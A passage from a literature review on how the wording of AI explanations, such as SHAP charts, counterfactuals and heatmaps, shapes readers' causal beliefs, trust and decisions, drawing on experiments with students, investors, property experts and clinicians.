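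Replacing "might cause" with "linked to" as a precaution is therefore unlikely to change much, whereas replacing "makes" with either should help. A re-analysis of 2014 data on exaggeration counted a headline as exaggerated only if readers would notice the difference, and by that standard only a fifth of the articles exaggerated. Writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, Fradera (2017) therefore suggests being more forgiving of press offices. The experiments with made-up words give a reason to doubt this conclusion, because if many readers take "linked to" as causal too, they may treat it like "might cause" because both mislead them.

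Wording may also matter less than the subject. In *Causal Language and Statistics Instruction*, Hill, Perrett and colleagues (2024) gave students in an introductory statistics course at an American university the results of imaginary studies, worded in one of six ways. In the study of vaping and anxiety, the two strongest versions reported that vaping "caused" or "led to" an increase in anxiety. The two middle versions reported that vaping was "associated with" an increased level of anxiety or with higher levels of anxiety. The two weakest versions compared students who vaped with students who didn't, and added that anxious students might be more likely to start vaping. Students then rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the link was causal. The question used "made" instead of "cause" to avoid revealing the experiment's purpose.

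The largest effect of wording was about seven points. At the start of the semester, "associated with" produced roughly as much confidence in a causal link as "caused" did, and only the versions that gave another explanation lowered it noticeably. At the end, "caused" stood out from the other five wordings, which were hard to tell apart. The course covered causal claims between the two surveys, but the second survey also used different topics, so the change can't be attributed to the teaching.

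Differences between topics were larger. Students were more confident of a causal link between vaping and anxiety, or between studying abroad and graduating, than between yoga and avoiding falls, even though the descriptions gave equally good evidence for each and the instructions told students to use only that evidence. If people read AI explanations the same way, they may see a factor as a cause under any heading when they can easily imagine how it would lead to the outcome, such as a small pay rise listed beside a prediction of resignation.

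### Adding a reason

Reports of a correlation often suggest why it exists. Myint, Leek and Jager (2018), in *Explanation of observational data engenders a causal belief about smoking and cancer*, tested the effect of one such explanation using a quiz question in an online data analysis course. The question described a study that found a strong relationship between smoking and lung cancer in a random sample. Students had to name the type of analysis. The correct answer was "inferential", which in this course meant generalizing an association to a larger population. Randomly chosen students also saw a sentence in which the study's researchers offered "the reason for this relationship", namely that smoke contains known carcinogens that make lung cells cancerous.

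More than 20,000 students answered the question in January 2013. The main comparison covers about 5,000 of them, who chose between "inferential", "causal", "predictive" and "mechanistic". The analysis was called causal by 16.6% of students who didn't see the extra sentence and 31.8% of those who did. When the course ran again that October, the shares were 14.3% and 34.2%. The extra sentence added no data and didn't change the study's methods. These students had just learned the definitions of each type of analysis, so they were probably better prepared than most people who read a risk score.

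However, smoking does cause lung cancer, and most of the students presumably knew that. People tend to judge the evidence for a claim partly by whether they find the claim plausible, and Myint and colleagues expect the effect would have been smaller with a less familiar example. They also describe the wording of the sentence as forceful. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the word "reason" from that of the biological mechanism that came with it. A list headed "reasons" normally gives no mechanism, so the heading alone might have a smaller effect. But a department head who sees six sickness absences on the list can easily think of a mechanism, such as burnout.

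### Why readers draw these conclusions

One explanation is that people treat a sentence as something a speaker has chosen to tell them. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg apply this idea to "because". In their example, a flatmate must pass both physiology and anatomy to get into medical school, and she is weak in one of them. When she says she got in because she passed anatomy, listeners naturally conclude that anatomy was her weak subject, though she hasn't said so. They work this out by assuming that she is cooperative, knows what happened and uses "because" in the normal way, and then asking what would make her remark sensible.

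Kirfel and colleagues tested this with short animations in which either colliding balls sent another ball through a gate or two office workers set off a motion detector. When the outcome needed two events, 89% of participants picked the less expected one as the cause. When either event would have been enough, only 32% did. Participants then read a fictional observer's explanation of a similar scene and judged whether the event he named had been likely or unlikely. If the outcome needed both events, they mostly inferred from "because" that he had named the unlikely one, although the explanation did not say so.

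People also draw inferences from which causal word a speaker chooses. *Causation, Meaning, and Communication* (Beller and Gerstenberg, 2025) shows that "caused", "enabled" and "affected" differ in how specific they are, and that when a speaker picks a vaguer word, listeners tend to infer that a more specific one would have been wrong.

A doctor who tells a patient "you're at risk because of your blood pressure" has usually picked that factor from several. The patient can reasonably infer that the blood pressure is unusual and that the doctor has medical grounds for mentioning it. A program can produce the same sentence by inserting whichever feature has the largest SHAP value. The blood pressure may still be unusual, but the program would have printed "because" with any top-ranked feature. A fixed heading such as "drivers" appears on every employee's record, so a manager can't learn anything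 about a particular employee from it.

Lassiter and Franke argue that inferring a cause from correlational language can be rational. They start from an old philosophical principle that any correlation that isn't an accident has some causal explanation. "A is associated with B" therefore implies some causal connection between the two, and listeners work out what it is by asking why the speaker mentioned it. For example, a sign on lift doors at the University of Edinburgh urges people to take the stairs and adds that active adults have greater cognitive function. If the link existed only because people with better cognitive function exercise more, it would be no reason to take the stairs. Readers therefore correctly take the sign to mean that exercise improves thinking, whether or not that is true.

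To see whether such inferences affect decisions, Lassiter and Franke asked people to imagine that they were space colonists who depended on a plant called xeliherb and had to decide whether to grow a second plant, ralocrop. Some participants read that scientists had found an association between high yields of xeliherb and the presence of ralocrop. Others read that yields were high whenever the scientists had also cultivated ralocrop, which describes an intervention. A third group read about the association, followed by a statement that there was no evidence that ralocrop caused better yields. A fourth group read about the association and learned that ralocrop grows only on very fertile ground, which suggests that good soil might explain both the ralocrop and the high yields.

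The experiment found no clear difference in how often people chose to grow both plants between those who read about an association and those who read about an intervention. With only about 50 people in each group, it could have missed a moderate difference. People were less likely to choose both when told there was no evidence of causation, but this was clear only in a version that mentioned a possible downside of growing the second plant. Every group read about ralocrop, and Lassiter and Franke acknowledge that the mention alone may have made people think it was useful.

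Their argument is persuasive when the speaker is human. A science team advising colonists would be unlikely to mention a plant if growing it were pointless. But the inference depends on the assumption that the speaker chose the information because it would help. A SHAP ranking doesn't leave out features that nobody should act on. Readers often can't know this, especially if suggested improvements appear next to the top predictors, as on Salesforce's panel. A manager who takes those predictors for causes may be reasoning well from a false assumption that the screen encourages.

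### Names, error rates and trust

Wording also affects how much people trust an automated system, which is separate from what they believe about causes. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) changed only the system's name. In their first study, 397 people each answered questions about one of ten terms. They saw "artificial intelligence" as more humanlike than most of the other terms, and as more capable than a "decision support system" or a "sophisticated statistical model". But when people compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, including medical diagnosis and evaluating job applications, its name made no significant difference. Langer and colleagues suggest that the comparison may have led people to think of every system as "not a human".

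In their second study, which was closer to a real workplace, 622 participants read about a decision-maker that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated a call-centre employee from recorded calls. Participants gave higher ratings for trust and fairness to an "algorithm" than to "artificial intelligence". They rated a "sophisticated statistical model" the best of any system for evaluating the employee and the worst for assigning work, so the most trusted name depended on the task. Each of these ratings came from a single question. On a seven-question measure of procedural justice, which covered matters such as freedom from bias, the name had no significant effect.

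Part of the study by Langer and colleagues repeated one by Lee, which had found little difference in trust between a human manager and an "algorithm" when the task was assigning work. Langer and colleagues also found little difference when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". But people trusted the system significantly less than the manager when it was called an "algorithm", Lee's own word, or given any of the other three names. Studies of trust may therefore disagree only because they use different names for the system.

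The wording used to describe a system's performance can also affect trust. Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose one of three systems for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The more accurate the system, the less transparent it was. Some people read accuracy rates, such as 95%, and others read the matching error rates, such as 5%. People who saw accuracy rates trusted the system they chose slightly more, by 0.18 points on a five-point scale. The framing explained only about 1% of the variation in trust and had no significant effect on which system people chose.

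Effects on behaviour may be larger in other settings. Hunsicker and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and Song, in which people solved a problem together with an AI system. Participants were more likely to change their answers towards the system's suggestion if they had read that it was 80% accurate than if they had read that it was wrong 20% of the time. Those who had read nothing about accuracy accepted its suggestions the most. This gives a company that wants users to rely on its system an incentive to leave the figure out.

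### From science reports to AI explanations

No published experiment appears to show people the same AI explanation and change only whether it lists "reasons", "factors", "drivers" or "predictors". The nearest experiments vary whether people get an explanation at all. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants saw a system's verdict that a statement was true or false, either alone or followed by "because" and an explanation. "Because" always came with an explanation, so the experiment can't isolate the word's effect. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that written explanations beside charts raised people's trust and their sense of understanding, but it also compared text with no text. Tešić and Hahn asked about causes, but they too compared predictions with and without an explanation.

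Some findings from the science reports probably also apply to AI explanations. "Associated with" is unlikely to stop readers from inferring a cause, particularly if "a higher risk" follows it. Because readers treat "makes" as more causal than "linked to", they may also treat "drivers" as more causal than "predictors" when either is used as a heading. This inference is weaker, since the experiments tested whole sentences and not headings, and the size of any such effect is unknown. In the study of statistics students, even replacing the weakest wording with the strongest moved confidence by only a few points on average, so changing a heading alone may have little effect when readers already regard the factors as causes.

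A bigger obstacle is that AI explanations are ambiguous in a way that science reports are not. In a science report, "because" links two things in the world. In "your score is high because you paid late", it links a feature to a score. Some readers will infer only that link, while others will conclude that paying late makes people default. None of the experiments on science statements offered participants these two readings, so they can't show how many people would infer the second from the first. Specialists sometimes make the same inference. One of the unsupported sentences that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* found in published papers calls a feature more important than another "for the underlying phenomenon", which extends a finding about the model to the world without using a causal verb.

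It is also unclear whether people treat software as a speaker. They may expect less care from a program than from a colleague, and so read less into its choice of words, or they may assume that it has analysed far more data than any colleague could. If the name "artificial intelligence" seems more humanlike than "computer program", people may be more willing to treat output labelled that way as a considered reason, but nobody seems to have tested this.

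The participants in these experiments were also mostly students and online volunteers with nothing at stake, and many read about invented things. A nurse who sees low blood pressure listed beside a sepsis alert may never think that it caused the sepsis, whatever the heading. A manager who has long believed that people who take a lot of sick leave aren't committed to their jobs could find that belief confirmed even under the neutral heading "predictors".

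## Do explanations of predictions change what people believe about causes?

A manager may have held a belief about sick leave before reading an explanation, so finding that belief afterwards is little evidence that the explanation caused it. Researchers have to compare people who saw the explanation with similar people who didn't, as Tešić and Hahn did in the experiment with Tom, the fictional friend who wants a higher salary.

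They recruited 93 adults in the UK and Ireland through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group read only that a range of factors are related to a higher salary. The prediction group read about an AI system that uses such factors to predict whether someone earns at least £30,000 a year, which was close to the UK median in 2020. The system predicted that Tom earned less than that. The explanation group saw the same prediction and a counterfactual explanation for each factor. One was that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

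All three groups answered questions about the same nine features. Education level and working in the public or private sector plausibly affect pay. Owning an office plant or a smart watch has no obvious connection to pay, while expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely to result from a high salary. The other two features were hours of sleep and going skiing several times a year. Participants rated each feature as a predictor of salary and as a recommendation to Tom, and said how confident they were in the predictor rating.

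The explanation group recommended the features significantly more strongly than the prediction and control groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Both groups that had read about the AI system rated the features higher as predictors than the control group did, but the explanation group's ratings were not significantly higher than the prediction group's. Tešić and Hahn conclude that people rate a predictor more highly once they know that an AI system uses it, and that a counterfactual explanation also makes them more likely to see it as a cause.

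The three groups gave similar recommendations about education and sector, probably because the control group already recommended both strongly and the scale stopped at 100. The difference between the groups came from the other seven features. If this holds outside the experiment, explanations will have the least effect on beliefs about obvious causes and will most increase belief in factors that readers would otherwise have dismissed.

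### Does a recommendation show a causal belief?

The effect was small: the group people were in accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. Tešić and Hahn describe the experiment as underpowered, meaning it had too few participants to reliably detect an effect of that size. They therefore repeated the comparison with about 45 people per group in a second experiment that also tested a warning about correlation and causation. Among people who didn't see the warning, recommendations were again highest with explanations, and explanations again made no significant difference to how people rated the features as predictors.

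One result changed in the repeat, where the prediction group also recommended the features more strongly than the control group did. A prediction may therefore shift causal beliefs a little even without an explanation. Because the repeat used the same features, questions and recruitment site, it is good evidence that the first result was not a fluke, but it doesn't show whether the result holds in other settings. Tešić and Hahn also cite a study by Warren and colleagues as evidence that counterfactual explanations encourage people to interpret an AI system's features causally.

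A harder problem is that the recommendations may not measure causal belief at all. An office plant is cheap, and a participant might recommend one a little more strongly because it can't hurt, or because the researchers seemed to be hinting at it. Also, the prediction question is about employees in general, while the recommendation and every explanation are about Tom. Someone who took the explanations as information about Tom in particular would have a reason to change only the recommendation. A more direct question would have been how likely Tom's salary is to rise if he buys the plant.

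Some of the increases in the recommendations may also have been reasonable. A correlation is some evidence of a causal connection, so a person who learns that office plants predict high salaries has reason to be slightly more open to the idea that plants help. But that person should first become more convinced that plant owners earn more. The explanation group's ratings of the features as predictors were not clearly higher than the prediction group's, which is the best reason to think that people misread the explanations. That argument assumes there was no difference, though, and a modest one could easily have gone undetected in groups of 30 or even 45 people.

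The explanations were also unusual. No real model produced them, and each of the nine stated that a single change would have moved Tom's predicted salary to £30,000 or more. It would be very odd for a real model to give a plant as much effect as a master's degree. Real counterfactual tools often combine several changes, and Tešić and Hahn suspect that such combinations would influence people less, because simple explanations tend to be more persuasive. But they expect an effect at least as large in subjects that people know less about than salaries. They did not test either of these ideas.

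Despite these problems, the experiment gives fairly good evidence that a counterfactual explanation makes people more willing to act on a feature. It gives weaker evidence that they have come to see the feature as a cause, though that is the most natural interpretation. The size of the effect in a real workplace is unknown.

### Beliefs that outlast the explanation

Participants in the salary experiment could see the explanation while they answered. If an explanation changes what people believe, it should still affect their decisions after they can no longer see it. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) looked for such lasting changes in two experiments that paid participants based on the quality of their decisions.

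In the first, 607 online participants played an investment game. In each round, they could keep 10 units of money or lend them to a borrower. Investors ended up with 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so lending made sense when repayment was more likely than not. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay. Investors saw ten of each borrower's traits, including patience, competitiveness, agreeableness and whether the borrower had older siblings.

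Participants first made decisions about ten borrowers on their own. They then made 20 more decisions with an AI system's prediction of whether each borrower would repay. Half the participants also saw an explanation from LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple model around each prediction. The explanation appeared as a coloured bar for each trait. Finally, everyone decided again about the original ten borrowers, without help. Participants never found out whether a borrower had repaid, so they could not learn from results.

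Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly each trait influenced the decision to lend. According to the bars used as explanations, competitive borrowers were less likely to repay, patient ones more likely, and agreeableness hardly mattered. While visible, the bars increased the influence of competitiveness by 240% and of patience by 95%, and reduced that of agreeableness by 45%. After the bars were removed, the influence of competitiveness was still up by 149% and that of patience by 59%. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on any trait's influence.

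However, the influence of agreeableness returned to its original level. Participants had considered it the most important trait at the start, and they followed the bars only while they could see them. The explanations strengthened participants' existing wariness of competitive borrowers and their inclination to trust patient ones.

The explanations also led to worse decisions. At the start, both groups made the more profitable choice about 60% of the time. With the AI system's help, people who saw only predictions made it 63% of the time, compared with 57.5% for people who also saw explanations, and a gap of about six points remained in the final round. Much of the loss came from decisions about very competitive borrowers whom the system expected to repay. People who saw explanations refused to lend to them in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21% for people who saw only predictions. The prediction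 already took competitiveness into account, so people counted the trait twice if they overruled the prediction because a long bar showed competitiveness weighing against the borrower.

In a working paper on the same experiment, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) also divided participants by how accurate they thought the AI system was. Those who put its accuracy at 75% or more changed how they used several traits, mostly in the direction of the explanations. The others made almost no lasting changes. The system was right about 70% of the time, so the people who learned most from the explanations tended to be those who overestimated its accuracy. The experiment did not randomly assign levels of trust, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

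The working paper also reports a lasting increase in the influence of gender, which disadvantaged men. The published version includes gender in the analysis but doesn't interpret the result, because gender had a significant influence in only one of the two groups at the start. Such an effect would be worrying in a real lender, but the evidence for it here is weak.

The second experiment tested 153 people who work in the German property industry. They first estimated how much three characteristics raise or lower a flat's price per square metre: the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. They then priced eight flats, either alone, with an AI system's predictions, or with both predictions and SHAP values in euros. Afterwards, they all estimated the three effects again without help.

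Those who had seen SHAP values changed their estimates by €299 on average, compared with about €166 in each of the other groups, and moved towards the values they had seen. They moved about 50% further when the SHAP value agreed with them on whether a characteristic raised or lowered the price. This difference was largest among experts who had been confident in their first estimate, while those who had been less sure showed no clear preference for explanations that agreed with them.

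Bauer and colleagues then asked everyone to price one flat in Chemnitz, a city in eastern Germany with a very different housing market. The SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne had added about €650 for a high share of Green voters and subtracted about €610 for a low one. Experts who had seen these SHAP values valued the Chemnitz flat at an average of €6,092 per square metre if the district had many Green voters and €3,140 if it had few. Experts who had seen only predictions gave averages of €4,600 and €5,141 respectively.

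The gap of almost €3,000 is more than twice the gap in the SHAP values. Each average comes from only a fraction of the 153 experts, so the exact figures mean little. The result for districts with many Green voters was also only marginally significant, and the experts' estimates were not significantly less accurate overall. Still, people with professional knowledge of the market seem to have applied a pattern from two rich western cities to a place where nobody had shown that it held.

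### Missing what an explanation leaves out

People may draw unsupported conclusions because they don't notice what an explanation leaves out. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw predictions of whether someone had a high or low risk of a chronic disease, based on seven features such as glucose, insulin and body mass index. Each participant saw four types of explanation:

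- the structure of the whole model, as an equation or a decision tree
- a decision surface, which is a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual explanation
- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall.

Each explanation came with two statements, which participants could mark as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart showed how much the model relied on body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. "Cannot infer" was therefore the correct response to a statement that raising both would increase the predicted risk.

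For statements that the explanation could settle, people answered correctly 85% of the time with the decision surface, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the model's structure. They did worse on statements it could not settle, where the highest score was 39%, with the counterfactual. Guessing among the three options would give 33%. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements each person saw, but people chose it less than twice on average.

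The gap between the two kinds of statement was largest for the bar chart and the decision surface, which participants also found easiest to understand. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easy to understand are also easy to over-interpret. With the bar chart and the model's structure, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" for a statement that the explanation couldn't settle were more confident than people who chose "cannot infer". This may be partly because people who feel unsure tend to choose "cannot infer", in which case their lower confidence doesn't indicate better judgement.

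Some of the wrong answers may also have come from sensible background knowledge. Most people have heard that a high body mass index goes with diabetes, and a model of diabetes risk could well have learned the same thing. Someone who marked the statement about body mass index and insulin as true may have been right about the model but wrong about what the chart showed. This may do no harm when the feature is familiar, but when it is unfamiliar the reader can only guess at the direction the chart leaves out.

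The counterfactuals led to the fewest unsupported conclusions in this study. This is compatible with the salary experiment because the two studies asked different questions. Xuan and colleagues asked whether the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones to the model, while Tešić and Hahn asked whether Tom should act on them. A reader could answer the first question well and still give Tom bad advice.

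Such errors may come from what psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". People believe they know how something like a bicycle or a crossbow works until they have to explain it, and then they lower their rating of their own knowledge. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read SHAP explanations. They watched 40 people do the task, then ran it online with 107 more.

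Chromik and colleagues asked participants to act as private lenders on a fictional website. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a predicted risk of default, and the shading of each cell showed how much that piece of information had contributed to the prediction. They rated their own understanding of the model lower after being tested on how it worked as a whole. The researchers had expected SHAP, the method used to calculate the contributions, to encourage an illusion of understanding, because a single number per feature hides how features combine. A bad credit record might count heavily against one applicant and barely affect another, and a lender who has seen only a few cases may infer a simple rule that the model doesn't follow.

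This is a reason to be careful with surveys in which people report understanding a system right after reading an explanation. They may sincerely think they understand it, then change their minds a few minutes later when asked to use what they know.

### When the explanation is partly wrong

The explanations used by Xuan and colleagues were faithful to the model, but real attributions may not be. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what people learn from explanations that are wrong to a known degree. To rule out prior knowledge, they used meaningless curves that a simulated AI system sorted into two classes. The curves were random, except that the researchers had added a peak to those in one class and a trough to those in the other. A heatmap highlighted the part of each curve that had supposedly determined its class.

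The 200 participants had to predict the system's classification. For one group, the highlighting was centred on the added peak or trough. For the other three, the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the right answer after each, and then did 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the right place | Correct predictions | Named the right rule | Agreed that they understood the AI |
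|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 14 of 51 | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | not given here |
| 70% | 54% | 4 of 50 | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 37% |

Guessing would give 50%, so people with the two worst explanations had learned almost nothing. Yet well over a third of them agreed that they understood how the system worked. The difference between explanations that were 100% and 85% correct was inconclusive. Some people with fully correct explanations did very well, but others did no better than chance.

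Baer and colleagues also asked people to describe the pattern the system used. Of the 23 people who were given fully correct explanations and got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, 12 named the peaks and troughs, nine described something else and two gave no pattern. Some of the nine may have understood more than they could express, because abstract shapes are hard to put into words. But others probably learned to use the heatmap while believing the system followed a rule that it didn't. At work, someone like that could predict the system's scores very well and still give colleagues a false account of what drives them.

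### False causes or poor understanding?

Only Tešić and Hahn asked a question whose answer depends mainly on causes. Their results are evidence that explanations can produce false causal beliefs, although a recommendation is an indirect measure of belief.

Bauer and colleagues show that explanations can change people's beliefs about the world as well as about the model, but those beliefs need not be causal. Competitiveness can help an investor predict whether a borrower will repay even if it doesn't cause repayment. Likewise, an estate agent can add €650 for a Green-voting district without thinking that Green voters push up prices, since they may simply live where flats are already expensive. The Chemnitz result comes closest to a causal mistake. Causes are more likely than proxies to work the same way in another city, so someone who took the Green vote for a cause would have had more reason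 to apply it there. But the experts may also have generalized too freely from a correlation, and nobody asked them what would happen to prices if more Green voters moved in.

The other three studies are about understanding the model. Xuan and colleagues asked about predicted risk, not about anyone's health, and Chromik and colleagues asked lenders how well they understood a system. Someone who doesn't notice that a chart leaves out the direction of an effect could plausibly also miss that it leaves out causes, but neither study tested this.

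In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, the simulated system was always right, so a person who misunderstood its rule also misunderstood how the curves really differed. But when a model has learned a misleading pattern and the explanation describes it accurately, as with asthma and pneumonia, a person can understand the model correctly and still be wrong about the world. Baer and colleagues propose varying the accuracy of the system and of the explanation separately. Such an experiment could show whether people recognize the pattern as the model's mistake or start to believe it.

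## How do clinicians and patients read and act on AI explanations?

Clinicians should be better than most people at telling a model's mistake from a fact about the world, because they know how diseases work. But they also have more reason to look for causes in an explanation, since they want something to treat. Patients want something they can change. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, give the example of a cardiologist who uses a risk calculator and tells a patient that their risk of cardiovascular disease is high. The patient will want to know why it is high and what would lower it, which are both questions about causes. An attribution or a counterfactual doesn't answer either question, because it describes only the calculator's score.

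To show how far an explanation of a score can differ from the real causes, Carriero and colleagues simulated a disease whose causes they had chosen themselves. In the simulation, smoking raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes kidney disease. Age causes it too. So does diabetes, which also leads doctors to prescribe insulin, but insulin itself has no effect on the kidneys. They fitted a model to 20,000 simulated hospital patients, using smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions but leaving out diabetes. The model predicted well. Given one patient with kidney disease and one without, it gave the higher risk to the right patient 80% of the time. The SHAP chart nevertheless gave a poor picture of the causes:

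| Feature | Effect on kidney disease in the simulation | Role in the SHAP chart |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin prescription | None | Most important feature, raises the predicted risk |
| High blood pressure | Causes it | Contributes much more than smoking |
| Age | Raises the risk | Lowers the predicted risk |
| Smoking | Causes it by raising blood pressure | Least important feature |

Insulin ranks first because it is a proxy for diabetes. Smoking ranks last because it adds little once the model includes blood pressure. The effect of age is reversed because the model was trained only on hospital patients, and the older ones have often been admitted for something else.

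A doctor who acted on the top factor would stop the insulin, which would not help the kidneys and could badly harm a patient with diabetes. Competent doctors would not do this because they know what insulin is for, but the danger is greater with features whose role in a disease is less well known. The simulation included no clinicians, so it shows that a causal reading can mislead, but not how often clinicians read explanations that way.

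### Checking a factor against experience

It is natural for clinicians to judge an explanation by whether it matches what they see at work. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to warn when a heart failure patient is about to get worse. Everyone saw the same real patient's risk explained by a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals and a short rule with two thresholds.

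Ten of the 15 said the SHAP chart agreed with their own judgement, and eight said something similar about the counterfactuals. One cardiologist had expected NT-proBNP, a substance the heart releases when it is under strain, to matter most, and was satisfied to see that it did. This is a sensible check on the model, since a heart failure model that ignored NT-proBNP would be suspect. But it doesn't show that a factor is a cause, because clinicians also expect to see familiar symptoms and markers. The same cardiologist called NT-proBNP "the key driver of decompensation risk" (decompensation is a sudden worsening of heart failure) and found it logical that the risk would fall if the level fell. The internist objected that doctors can't influence NT-proBNP directly. The interviews were in German, so the exact word "driver" matters little, but the two clinicians clearly drew different conclusions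 from the same number.

The counterfactual table also implied that more haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, would lower the risk. Six interviewees thought such tables could help them choose a treatment, and one said they showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue". Another cardiologist warned that someone might wrongly give a transfusion to raise the haemoglobin. A third, looking at the SHAP chart, planned to investigate anaemia or iron deficiency. This response is safer because it treats the low value as a reason to look for a cause.

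These interviews recorded what clinicians thought of the explanations, including whether they trusted them, but did not measure causal belief or accuracy. Each clinician saw only one patient, and one of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype, which may have discouraged criticism.

Intensive care staff in Australia described a similar check. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed seven doctors and seven nurses a screen with a patient's risk of deterioration and "3 main factors" behind it. The factors came from two explanation methods, which did not always agree. Twelve of the 14 clinicians indicated that they trust a tool more when it fits their own understanding of the patient. Few minded the disagreement between methods as long as the alert was right. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously even if its explanation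 was poor, because staff would have to find out what was wrong anyway.

Twelve clinicians saw the explanation as a prompt to review the patient and weighed it with everything else they knew. One senior doctor would trust the tool to list which patients to see first, but not to choose a drug or a dose. Mistaking the listed factors for causes can do little harm here, because the clinician looks for the cause at the bedside. Rahman and colleagues studied opinions about trust and usefulness, and showed only correct predictions, so we can't tell from the interviews what the same clinicians would do after a false alarm.

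In the kidney simulation, the check would mislead a doctor about two of the four features. Insulin would probably pass, because doctors often see kidney disease in patients who take it. Age would fail, and a doctor might then distrust the model even though it described hospital patients correctly. The check would work better on the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk, because most doctors would find that rating odd enough to investigate.

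### When the model is wrong

If clinicians compare explanations with what they know, a strange explanation should make them doubt the prediction. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

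The clinicians assessed two patients without help and six with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas of the X-ray that the model relied on. With the biased model, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age, rather than the lungs.

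Without help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The heatmaps therefore recovered only about two points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, that the team had thought the faulty explanations were obvious and had expected participants to notice them.

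The study measured diagnostic accuracy, but a diagnosis is a judgement about causes, here about what was stopping a patient from breathing properly. The biased model therefore gave clinicians false beliefs about causes, mainly through its predictions. Nobody asked the clinicians whether the heatmaps had made them think that weak bones had something to do with pneumonia. It seems more likely that many ignored the heatmaps or didn't know how to interpret them. The study was an online survey, and clinicians might look more carefully with a real patient.

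Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, used eye-tracking glasses to record where 19 intensive care doctors looked while treating a mannequin in a hospital simulation suite. The doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, both common treatments for sepsis. They then saw an AI recommendation on a large screen, with four explanations, and could change the doses. Some of the recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

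The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in the unsafe cases and 75 times in the safe ones, a difference too small to be conclusive with so few doctors. On average, they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

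This study measured attention, prescriptions and opinions about usefulness, not causal belief. Its results are a reason to be wary of surveys in which clinicians praise explanations. They are weaker evidence that explanations can't help with unsafe advice, because the researchers showed the same explanations whether the recommendation for a patient was safe or unsafe. The explanations therefore offered little to help doctors tell the two apart, and doctors may have been right to look elsewhere.

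### Evidence that explanations help

Other studies have found that explanations improve diagnosis. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports on 76 dermatologists who assessed skin lesions with AI predictions alone and with predictions plus explanations. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to finding melanomas and recognising harmless moles, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four dermatologists did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations specific to dermatology increased doctors' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Such explanations may be easier to check than a coloured patch on an X-ray, which leaves the doctor to work out which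 features in that area influenced the prediction.

Doctors can become more accurate by accepting correct advice more often, without catching more of the system's errors. Haas and colleagues describe an experiment in which heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy but made them less likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* provides no evidence on catching errors, because the researchers included only cases in which the advice was correct.

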